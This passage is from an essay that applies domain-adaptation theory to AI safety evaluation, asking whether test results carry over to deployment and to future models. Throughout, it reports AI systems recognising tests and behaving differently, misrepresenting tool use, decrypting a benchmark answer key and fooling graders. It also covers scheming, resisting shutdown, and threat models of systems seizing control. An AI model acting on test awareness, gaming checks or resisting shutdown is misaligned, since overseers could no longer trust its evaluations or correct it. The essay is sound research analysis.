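The harassment rate was about 330 times higher on the difficult prompts than in real use, a difference of 0.21. The distance between the difficult prompts and real use is therefore at least 0.21, because the two misbehaviour rates can't differ by more than that distance. For extremism and non-violent wrongdoing, failures occurred in real use but not on the difficult prompts.

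The simulated conversations were much harder to tell from real ones. The detector flagged at most 14% of them, no more than 2.6 times the rate for production conversations, and showed a half-divergence of at most 0.09. Even if the true distance were no larger, the bound would add as much as 9,000 per 100,000 to the forecasts in the table, the highest of which is 36.5. An additive allowance is of no use for rare events, as with the spam filter that errs once in a hundred thousand messages.

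The simulations gave far better forecasts than this. Predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale across 60 combinations of category and model. Where the rate of a type of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between releases, simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases, and the difficult prompts did so in 7. However, simulation was no better overall than assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as the previous model, though it was better in the categories that changed.

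The largest forecasting error concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses a browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. The forecast was 1.7 per 100,000 and the actual rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues split such errors into a part due to the simulated environment and a part due to changes in what users ask. To measure the first, they ran GPT-5.4 in simulation on conversations from its own deployment and compared the result with production. To measure the second, they compared that run with one on the earlier model's conversations. The worst errors came mostly from differences between the simulated and real environments. With a perfect copy of the real environment, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

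The evidence for these forecasts is their success on a few successive models from one company. Williams and colleagues warn against taking this as evidence that the method would still work after a sudden change in a model's abilities. The rates also depend on the grader, which relies on the model's written reasoning to judge intent for some kinds of deception.

### Being able to tell and acting on it

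A system may recognise every test and behave no differently in them. Suppose, in an invented example, that a system suspects a test in 80% of test situations and 5% of real ones. It never misbehaves when it suspects a test and misbehaves 2% of the time when it doesn't. It then misbehaves in 0.4% of tests and 1.9% of real use. If suspicion is the only thing that matters, and has the same effect in both domains, then

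T − S = (share suspected in tests − share suspected in real use) × (misbehaviour rate without suspicion − rate with it)

which here is 0.75 × 0.02 = 0.015. The first factor is at most the distance between the domains. The second measures how much the system acts on its suspicion. The bound amounts to assuming that the second factor is 1, and most research on evaluation awareness concerns only the first.

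One way to estimate the second factor is to change a system's belief about being tested while keeping the task the same. In September 2025, researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026), the study found that reasoning about being evaluated causes models to take fewer covert actions. Some of the improvement measured after training may therefore have come from models recognising the tests, and that part would not carry over to real use.

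Results from other experiments are mixed. Heidari and colleagues also cite Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff, who found that stated awareness of being tested had little effect on the behaviour of openly available reasoning models, and Aranguri and Bloom, who found that it raised Kimi K2.5's refusal rate on one safety benchmark. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, thezvi discusses the system card that Anthropic published with that model and quotes its finding that suppressing the model's internal representations of being tested modestly increased some forms of misbehaviour. Acting on this awareness can also distort tests of ability. The same model sometimes worked out which benchmark it was taking, and on two of 1,266 problems it decrypted the answer key.

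It is hard to tell from what a model writes how often it acts on its awareness of being tested. Li and colleagues report, citing Anthropic's system card, that the share of tests in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 remarked on being tested rose from 20% to 80% over its training. Souly and colleagues found such remarks in 26.5% of their scenarios for Sonnet 4.5 and 12.7% for the Opus 4.5 preview. When the models reasoned before answering, the shares were 36.3% and 17.1%. They found no sabotage by any of the four models they tested, but note that a model might sabotage research only when it is confident it won't be caught.

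More recent models also show this awareness. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 remarks on being tested significantly more often than earlier models did. It also reports significant rates of evaluation awareness in Claude Mythos 5, which the model does not always put into words. Heidari and colleagues mention a case in which an outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on a leading model's alignment because the model remarked on being tested too often for the results to be reliable.

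A model that doesn't mention being tested may still be aware of it, so its silence is weak evidence that it is unaware. In each of six open models, Heidari and colleagues found a direction in the internal activations that separates a prompt attributed to a "real user" from the same prompt attributed to an "AI evaluator". At each model's best layer, this direction separated benchmark questions from real users' prompts with an area under the ROC curve above 0.7. Yet a judge model found no sign of awareness in at least 93.9% of each model's answers, and the internal signal hardly predicted which answers would show awareness. The number of answers flagged also depended heavily on the judge's scoring scale. For the post-trained Olmo models, the judge gave a score above 0 to roughly 3–6% of answers on a scale from 0 to 3, but to more than half on a scale from 0 to 100.

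### Situations that nobody can safely sample

All these measurements concern situations that researchers can observe, but Karnofsky argues that the most important situations cannot be observed in advance. He compares developers to King Lear, who gave his kingdom to the daughters who flattered him and learned their real opinion of him only when they had power over him. Developers can test AI systems while humans decide which systems to modify or shut down, but no one can run a clean test of a situation in which many capable systems have a real chance to take control. Karnofsky calls this change arguably the "most inconvenient possible distributional shift", since the systems might behave differently precisely because they are no longer under control. Regulators could measure Volkswagen's cars on the road and study their software, but nobody should give an AI system a real opportunity to disempower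 humanity in order to see what it does, and its internal workings may be too opaque to read.

In the sixth essay of his series "How do we solve the alignment problem?", Joe Carlsmith distinguishes safe inputs from dangerous ones, which give an AI system a genuine option of successful rogue behaviour. Developers need the system to reject such options, but they can train and test it only on safe inputs. He calls this problem "generalization without room for mistakes", because nobody could try again after a full loss of control.

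Safe and dangerous inputs never overlap, so the total variation distance between their distributions is 1 and the bound is vacuous. We deliberately don't collect the target labels, whereas the spam provider could have collected them by waiting a month. The rules "always follow instructions" and "follow instructions unless disobeying would succeed" agree on every safe input and disagree on every dangerous one, much as "green" and "grue" agree on every emerald observed so far. We therefore can't determine which rule a system follows from safe tests alone, however many we run.

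Carlsmith lists difficulties that make the problem worse, and several correspond to parts of the bound. Developers may be unable to recognise misbehaviour even on safe inputs, for instance because they can't tell whether an answer is honest. The measured source error would then be too low. A system that hides its intentions would push the gap towards the worst case that the distance allows. As systems become more capable, more situations give them dangerous options, so developers can safely test fewer situations.

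The argument does not show that a system will misbehave. Carlsmith is confident that his friend Bob wouldn't kill him, although Bob has never had the chance, and he notes that some complex engineering projects, such as the moon landing, succeeded on the first safety-critical try. A system also only needs to behave well on the dangerous inputs it actually meets. But Carlsmith's confidence in Bob comes from knowing what kind of person Bob is, and we would need a comparable reason to think an AI system isn't following the rule "follow instructions unless disobeying would succeed".

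### Better tests, monitoring and transparency

More realistic tests reduce the distance between the domains. Williams and colleagues tried this for programming agents, which are difficult to simulate because each action depends on files and services outside the conversation. They had a language model imitate the tools' responses, and gave it the original conversation, a copy of the code, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. A second model tried to pick the real transcript from a pair in which the other was simulated. It chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the imitator had none of these resources and 49.5% when the imitator had all of them.

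Making a test more realistic can't remove clues in the task itself that it is a test. Souly and colleagues reply that if the same tasks occur in real use, a system will have the same suspicions there, so the tests remain representative. This narrows the target from all real use to real opportunities for sabotage. The distance between the tests and that target may be small, but there are hardly any real cases to check it against. Tests of dangerous inputs can only imitate the option of taking control, and a system able to exploit a real opportunity might recognise an imitation.

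Detecting rare failures takes larger samples or better-chosen ones. If a failure occurs once in ten million conversations, a simulation of one million has about a 10% chance of containing it. If a million random conversations contain no failures, we can be 95% confident that the rate is below about three in a million, which still allows up to about 3,000 failures in a billion conversations. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling more heavily where failures are likely and then correcting for the bias. This reduces the uncertainty from sampling, but only for kinds of situation that the old conversations contain.

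Monitoring real use supplies the missing target labels, so the distance isn't needed for the period monitored. Karnofsky mentions randomised audits, in which developers make extra efforts to catch deception in some cases. If the system can't tell which interactions they will audit, the audited ones are a random sample of the target, and the ordinary guarantee for one fixed rule applies. Auditing 10,000 interactions gives a misbehaviour rate within 0.014 of the true one, with 95% confidence. The auditors must be able to recognise misbehaviour, and the result applies to later months only if use changes little. Williams and colleagues found that misbehaviour rates often varied more within one model's deployment than between successive models.

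Outsiders don't have the logs and usually can't see the model's full reasoning, so Williams and colleagues repeated their simulation with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to a factor of 2.44, which is still good enough for a rough ranking of risks.

Realistic tests and monitoring do not provide labels for inputs on which a single failure would be catastrophic, because an audit would find the failure too late. For these inputs, Carlsmith puts his hope in studying how behaviour changes across many safe situations, including shifts that resemble the one from safe to dangerous, and in tools that make a system's reasoning visible. These methods would give grounds for excluding some of the rules the system might be following, though they would not shorten the distance between its tests and its deployment. Carlsmith says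 that adequate success will require significant scientific progress.

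## What would the distance between past AI systems and future ones be?

A company can test a system it is about to release, but evidence about systems that do not exist yet has to come from other systems. What was true of those may be false of their successors, so the bound must again include the joint error λ, which it did not need for one fixed system.

### Whole systems as cases

To apply the Ben-David bound here, we can treat each AI system as a single input. Its features might include its training compute, its training method and the length of the tasks it can complete. The label is 1 if some property held, such as a particular safety method working on the system, and 0 otherwise. A hypothesis is a forecasting rule, such as "the method works on any system trained with less than a certain amount of compute". The source domain is the systems that exist, and the target domain is the systems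 the conclusion is about. This setup helps work out what the bound would require, but it is not an established way of forecasting AI.

Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, come close to building such a distance. They further trained 17 language models on 32 small datasets. Some datasets were harmless and others had a narrow flaw, such as business advice that flatters the user. Training on a narrow flaw can make a model misbehave in many other ways, an effect known as emergent misalignment. Each case in the study combines a model, a dataset and one of 16 kinds of misbehaviour, and is labelled 1 if the training made that misbehaviour clearly more common. They fitted a forecasting rule on the 12 weaker models and tested it on the five strongest, using datasets the rule had not seen.

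The rule combines four numbers available before training starts. The first two are how often that kind of misbehaviour emerged in earlier runs and how often the model already misbehaves in that way. The other two are scores from a language model that reads the dataset and judges how strongly and how broadly it pushes towards misbehaviour. On the stronger models, the rule had an area under the ROC curve of 0.801, where 0.5 is chance. The area was still about 0.80 when the researchers chose at random which models and datasets to hold out, so moving from weaker to stronger models made the forecasts almost no less accurate.

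### Too few systems, and none from the future

The spam provider had the new user's emails, though not the labels saying which were spam, but no one has comparable data from future AI systems. A company may know how much compute its next system will use, but not how long a task that system will be able to complete, and nobody knows how developers will train systems in ten years.

The theory also defines a domain as a probability distribution, but AI systems are not sampled from one. A few companies build them, often by improving their own earlier systems. Of the 17 models in Chen and colleagues' study, seven are from the Qwen family and five are from OpenAI, so they are far from 17 independent samples.

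Suppose that someone nevertheless had descriptions of 12 past systems and 12 future ones, all drawn independently. The simplest useful class of rules, thresholds on compute, has a VC dimension of 1. With δ = 0.05, the sampling term of the bound is

4√[ (2 ln 24 + ln 40) / 12 ] ≈ 3.7

This term alone makes the bound vacuous. It falls below 1 only with about 260 systems from each side, and below 0.1 with about 42,200. The constant 4 is generous, but halving it still leaves the term at 1.8 for 12 systems. The term is larger for richer rules. For example, a weighted sum of three features with a threshold has a VC dimension of 4, which raises the term for 12 systems to 6.2.

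Labels are scarce too. If we fix a single rule in advance and test it on 12 systems, the ordinary guarantee only places its true error within 0.39 of the measured error. If a safety method worked on all 12, an exact calculation still allows a failure rate of up to 22% among systems of the same kind, with 95% confidence. Chen and colleagues divided each model into many cases, which gave them 2,336 cases for fitting the rule. That many cases can greatly improve a rule's predictions on new datasets for the same 12 models, but the relevant sample size for predictions about a new model is closer to 12. Their results levelled off at about 1,000 cases.

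Past systems have no label for some properties. For example, it only makes sense to ask whether a system secretly follows a different plan from the one it announces if the system can carry out plans. If a system can write only a paragraph, we can't learn how it would behave in charge of a month-long project, however many of its paragraphs we read.

### A threshold that separates the past from the future

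Even with data from thousands of systems, the bound would be vacuous, because the divergence is at its maximum. Let the target be the systems that will use more training compute than any system so far. The rules "the method always works" and "the method works up to the largest amount of compute used so far" agree about every past system and disagree about every future one. If H contains both, the half-divergence is 1, so the bound on the target error is at least 1 even if the source error and λ are 0.

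The same thing happens in the study by Chen and colleagues, who ranked the models by a public capability index. The 12 weaker models scored between 9 and 23 and the five stronger ones between about 24 and 37, so a threshold between 23 and 24 separates the two groups perfectly. The bound would therefore have been vacuous for any class that contains thresholds on this index, although the forecasts carried over well.

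If the target includes small future systems, compute no longer separates it from the source, but the training method might, and the release date always will. A rule such as "the method works on systems released before 2027" depends on a date, as Goodman's predicate "grue" does.

The largest density ratio, from an earlier section, is no more useful here because it is infinite. The learner that may refuse is more informative. Suppose H contains only rules of the form "the method works below this amount of compute", and one of them is right about both past and future systems. If the method worked on every past system, the data don't show where it stops working, so the learner has to refuse every larger system. But if the method already failed on the biggest past systems, every rule that fits the data implies that it will fail on bigger ones. For this class, only evidence of failure carries over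 to larger systems. This assumes that a method which stops working as compute grows never starts working again.

### Leaving features out

The obvious remedy is to remove from H the rules that can tell the past from the future. Suppose H contains only "the method always works" and "the method never works". These two disagree about every system, whenever it was built, so the divergence is 0 and we can't blame it for a vacuous bound. If the method worked on 95% of past systems and will work on 90% of future ones, λ is 0.05 + 0.10 = 0.15. The bound on the rule "always works" is then

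0.05 + 0 + 0.15 = 0.20

and the actual target error is 0.10. That is a useful limit. But if the method is going to fail on every future system, the best single rule for both domains is "never works". In that case λ is 0.95 and the bound is 1. The past data are identical in the two cases.

If H leaves out compute, the bound is therefore informative only to someone who already assumes that compute doesn't affect whether the method works. As with "grue", all the risk is then in λ, which Redko and colleagues call the nonestimable term of such bounds.

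There can be good reasons to leave a feature out. Chen and colleagues' rule has no term for capability, and an analysis of their data found that the choice of dataset mattered far more than the choice of model. They also used a simple linear combination because more flexible rules overfitted the weaker models and generalized worse. Their choice worked well, but they could find that out only because the five stronger models already existed.

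Studies disagree about features such as size. *aiXamine* (2026), an evaluation of the safety, security and privacy of language models, reports that within a family of models safety rises with size up to about 4 billion parameters and then flattens, which would justify ignoring size above this point. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) found no consistent relation between size and safety, and in most families of open models the larger ones tended to be more vulnerable to attack. Both studies found that the final stage of training, in which developers shape a model's behaviour, makes a large difference. Two models built on the same base but given different final training can differ more in safety than models from different companies. The training method is also the feature in which future systems are most likely to differ from every past one.

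### Which term each side disputes

Few people who argue about future AI claim it will look like present AI. Those who generalise from present systems usually use rules that ignore scale, and if H contains only such rules, the disagreement is about the source error and λ.

The source error is disputed because people disagree about how well present systems behave. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, writes in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* that most current language models are "pretty well aligned". Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* takes the opposite view and complains, among other things, that the systems oversell their work. Its author mostly gives them difficult tasks whose results are hard to check, often in agents that run for a long time without supervision, and concedes that this makes misalignment more common and more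 visible than in typical use. Both descriptions could be accurate, since a source error depends on which situations we count. If future systems will mainly do long tasks that people can't easily check, Redwood Research's sample is more relevant, although it is less typical of present use.

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, in effect expects a large λ. In a 2022 essay, he predicts that at some point an AI system will start to do well far outside its training, in fields such as physics and bioengineering, and that its alignment will fail at the same time. He calls this the "sharp left turn" and summarizes it as "capabilities generalize further than alignment".

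He argues that improving systems are drawn towards general competence as if into a well, because many different tasks teach the same lessons about how to think accurately, and the logic behind those lessons holds everywhere. But competence can serve any goal, and nothing comparable draws a system's goals towards the ones its developers intended. In his words, "There's no analogous alignment well to slide into." He adds that competence undermines earlier safety training. A system that has learned to accept shutdown out of habit may later work out that almost any goal is easier to reach if it stays switched on.

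Soares illustrates this with an invented company that trains a system to obey, to let its operators remove it from games and to answer moral questions well. The training works, and the company concludes that alignment is easy. After the turn, the training that stopped the system from persuading itself that bad situations are unlikely still works, but the training to accept shutdown does not. The source, the target and the divergence are the same for both properties, so only λ differs, being small for accurate reasoning and large for accepting shutdown.

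Soares's main evidence is evolution, which selected our ancestors strictly for leaving descendants but produced people who invented condoms. He calls this the only real example we have of intelligence being developed, so the evidence is a single case. *You Are What You Eat* (2025) gives a more direct reason, arguing that the final stages of training may make only shallow changes to a model, which a shift in the data can disrupt more easily than its core abilities. It also notes that theory and evidence about which structures survive which shifts are still limited.

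On the other side, *Alignment will happen by default* argues from research on language models that "intent-alignment is basically happening". It describes current systems as nice and somewhat naive, even as developers apply more and more reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for results. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, a reply to a book by Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, gives two reasons to expect a small λ. First, models trained to follow instructions in a narrow area, such as answering questions in English, also follow instructions in other languages and in programming. The concept was already in the model, so little training was necessary. Second, the post uses the evolutionary analogy as evidence for optimism. Most people still want children, and want their own, so what evolution selected for has survived an enormous change of circumstances.

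*“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* reviews a further argument, from Beren Millidge and Quintin Pope, that it is usually easier to know what one wants than how to bring it about. Someone with no idea how to make a deadly plague can still be firmly against making one. If a system learns human preferences at all, it learns preferences about things that nobody can do yet, so its alignment would extend further than its abilities.

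The review attributes much of the disagreement to different assumptions about autonomy. If people take part in every step and react to each new discovery, they can say what they want as new options appear. But a system that generates ideas, judges them and builds on them without people creates its own change of domain, as humanity did when it invented contraception and video games. The review's author is mostly pessimistic, because this autonomy is what would make such systems valuable. In terms of the construction, the two sides disagree about whether the feature "learns on its own" may be left out of H. Present systems provide few cases of learning on their own.

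Hubinger's position lies between these two. He thinks present systems are well aligned but that this is weak evidence about the difficult part of the problem. In early 2024 he listed three ways a system's goals could go wrong and gave a probability that each would be catastrophic. He later reviewed them.

| Source of misalignment | Estimate in early 2024 | Later assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction of text alone, at sufficient scale | 5–10% | Lowered to 1–5%, since it has not appeared despite much scaling |
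| Reinforcement learning that brings out a bad character the model learned from text | 10–15% | Has appeared, but only in forms that are easy to detect |
| Reinforcement learning on long tasks in the real world, which rewards gaining resources and influence | 20–25% | Still the greatest concern, and developers had hardly begun such training |

Hubinger treats past systems as good evidence about future ones only in the first row, because developers had already scaled up that kind of training and checked the results. For the second row, he gives a reason to expect future systems to differ. A weak model imitates a superintelligence badly, so training selects characters from fiction about AI, whose misbehaviour is crude. A stronger model can imitate one well, so training may select characters that hide their intentions better. In the third row, he worries about a feature that almost no system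 had when he wrote. He concludes only that success elsewhere has not ruled out alignment failing there.

### Aligning one generation at a time

*If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* also argues that nobody has to cross the whole distance at once. Suppose developers can train agents to follow instructions reliably on research tasks that would take an expert a year, where people can still check the work. They could then ask these agents to build a system that people can trust with two-year tasks, ask that system to build its successor, and so on. Each generation only has to align one slightly more capable than itself.

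One objection is that many small shifts add up to the large one. By the triangle inequality, this is true for an unchanged rule. The post's answer is that "the labor directed at oversight scales commensurably with AI capability", meaning that as systems do work that is harder to check, they also put more work into checking.

That answer amounts to claiming that each generation will supply correct labels for the next. In gradual self-training, labels passed on this way stayed correct when each step was smaller than the margin. Nobody has measured anything like a margin between an AI system that follows instructions and one that only appears to.

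The post suggests two ways for weaker agents to supervise a stronger one. Many one-year agents can jointly grade one two-year agent. Or the weaker agents can collect questions about past events with recorded answers, withhold the answers from the stronger system, and grade its forecasts. The second way provides true labels, but only for questions that have a recorded answer. There is no record of what a system does when it could successfully disobey.

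In the discussion below the post, one critic argues that the plan assumes what it sets out to prove, since its first step needs an agent that people can already trust. Another points out that people can check automatically whether a system tampered with the tests for its code, but can't easily tell whether a change to a successor makes it more obedient or better at evading oversight. An early experiment with human feedback shows the danger, as a simulated robot hand learned to look as if it were holding a ball because the human graders could not tell the difference.

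Suppose alignment survives each step with a probability of 98%, independently of the other steps. It then survives ten steps with a probability of about 82%, and 34 steps with a probability of about 50%. The constant 98% conflicts with the second version of the post's argument, which is that systems that follow instructions in some situations build systems that follow them in more. If so, the later steps are safer than the first. As in the earlier chains of domains, much depends on whether the labels at each step are true.

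### What carried over between recent generations

Chen and colleagues' forecaster is a clear but modest case of a regularity that held in stronger models. It was right 69.7% of the time on a test set with equal numbers of both labels. The researchers measured misbehaviour with multiple-choice questions, and when they used the forecasts to clean up training data, the benefit in open-ended conversations was unclear. All the training runs used supervised learning from examples. The new domain was also close to the old one, since the strongest model in the first group and the weakest in the second scored almost the same on the capability index. The five "stronger" models were weaker than the language models tested as forecasters, which did badly when asked directly, with areas under the curve between 0.48 and 0.65.

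The same study has some tentative evidence about how much results from weaker systems help. Some forecasters received a table of how weaker models had reacted to the dataset in question. They did worse than the fitted rule, which had no such results and relied on a reading of the data. The comparison isn't clean, because these forecasters were language models following a prompt, but knowing the outcome for weaker models was clearly not enough to match the rule.

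Trends in safety have been less stable. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) compares how much Google's Gemini models flatter their users, on a scale where a higher score means more flattery. In generation 2.5 the larger model, Pro, scored 1.94 and the smaller one, Flash, scored 1.71. In generation 3.0 the Pro models averaged 1.46 and Flash 1.53. A prediction based on generation 2.5 that larger models flatter more would therefore have been wrong for generation 3.0. The study suggests that a change in Google's training methods may explain the reversal but can't confirm it.

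*Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) reports how the success rate of attacks changed between two phases of testing. The attacks covered eight releases from four model families and used prompts of text alone or text with images.

| Family | Change in successful attacks | Expected harm compared with the other families |
|---|---|---|
| GPT | +8% overall (+18% with images, −4% with text only) | Between the extremes |
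| Claude | +10% | Lowest in both phases |
| Pixtral | −7% | Highest in both phases |
| Qwen | −5% | Between the extremes |

A forecast that safety would improve with each release was wrong for two of the four model families, and whether it held for GPT depended on the kind of prompt. A forecast that the safest and riskiest families would keep their places was right. Model rankings also held under many distribution shifts in Miller and colleagues' image experiments. But four families are a small sample, and we can learn little from a ranking about whether the safest system is safe enough.

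*Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026) follows four generations of Google's Gemma models. The researchers developed a collection of attacks against each model and replayed it on the others. If old attacks still work on newer models, the apparent improvement is superficial, and if new attacks also work on older models, they exploit a weakness those models already had. This measures transfer in each direction separately, as the transfer exponent does. As the title indicates, safety did not change steadily in one direction. However, the researchers had only three runs per model, so their test for a difference between two models could never give a p-value below 0.10, and the evidence about a trend is thin even for these models, which anyone can download and attack.

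Some weaknesses have lasted much longer. In 2013 researchers discovered that tiny, deliberately chosen changes to an image can make a neural network misclassify it. Large pretrained models have the same weakness, and the main partial remedy is still to train on such altered inputs. This fits the earlier result for thresholds, in which failures carried over more readily than successes.

Alignment midtraining is a recent safety method that tries to give a model good motivations before the final stage of training. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026), it improved the results of later training under favourable conditions. But its effects carried over inconsistently to behaviour that the researchers could not demonstrate in the training data, and small amounts of conflicting data later on could override them. The experiments covered Gemma 3, Gemma 4 and GLM-4.5, mostly in one simple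 setting with one run per condition, and the leading companies may have better versions of the method.

*Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) suggests that a general improvement might not include the behaviour that matters most to Soares. It scored models on 37 kinds of behaviour and found a general factor, meaning that models which did well on some kinds tended to do well on others. Self-preservation was the only behaviour that went against this factor, so a trend in average alignment scores would be a poor guide to whether a system accepts being shut down. The study compares models with one another, and its researchers leave tracking them over time to future work.

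Experts also have a poor record of predicting how models generalise. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) points out that researchers have repeatedly been surprised, for example when models failed to draw true conclusions that followed from their training data, and when training on narrow misbehaviour led to broad misbehaviour. Models generalised less than expected in the first case and more than expected in the second, so these surprises don't give a simple correction for the next forecast.

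### What would change their minds

Soares lists in advance some evidence that would not change his mind. He expects systems to improve on many measures of alignment before a sharp left turn, so he gives little weight to good answers to moral questions. A technical understanding of intelligence could undermine his view. So might seeing systems pass certain capability thresholds without a sharp left turn, though he can only hope to recognise those thresholds when he sees them. A superintelligence that stayed aligned would convince him, but too late to matter. He admits that this is inconvenient, since most of the early warning he expects is evidence that people have already seen. His prediction is also hard to test, because both he and his opponents expect a string of successful generations first.

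A failure on tasks similar to those in training would be the most damaging observation for those who expect alignment to carry over. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* relies on agents that learned to follow instructions on year-long research tasks continuing to do so on similar tasks. The author concedes that early agents of this kind might scheme against their developers. If an agent deliberately sabotaged research of the sort it had trained on, the first step of the argument would fail, and showing this would require no assumption about distant systems.

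The claim that oversight keeps pace with capability is testable now. Developers could plant known faults, such as a hidden goal, in a stronger model and have a weaker model search for them. If the share of faults it finds stays level over several generations, that would support the claim, while a falling share would mean that the labels get worse along the chain. The planted faults would have to resemble natural ones, but a fault that a developer can think of may be easier to find than one that arises by itself.

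Hubinger proposes similar experiments for long-horizon training, using what he calls model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately make misaligned in a way they know how to detect. Researchers could train a model to run a business for profit over a long period, for example, and check whether it hoards resources or pretends to obey. In the construction, such a model is a labelled case with the feature value that past systems lacked, so it narrows the gap between source and target before future systems exist. If several such models stayed honest, his estimate of 20–25% should fall, as his estimate for text prediction did, and if they learned to hide their goals, it should rise. He also wants better tools for examining a model's internals, because a more capable model may pretend more convincingly in a test, but it isn't clear that it can avoid thinking about the fact that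 it is pretending.
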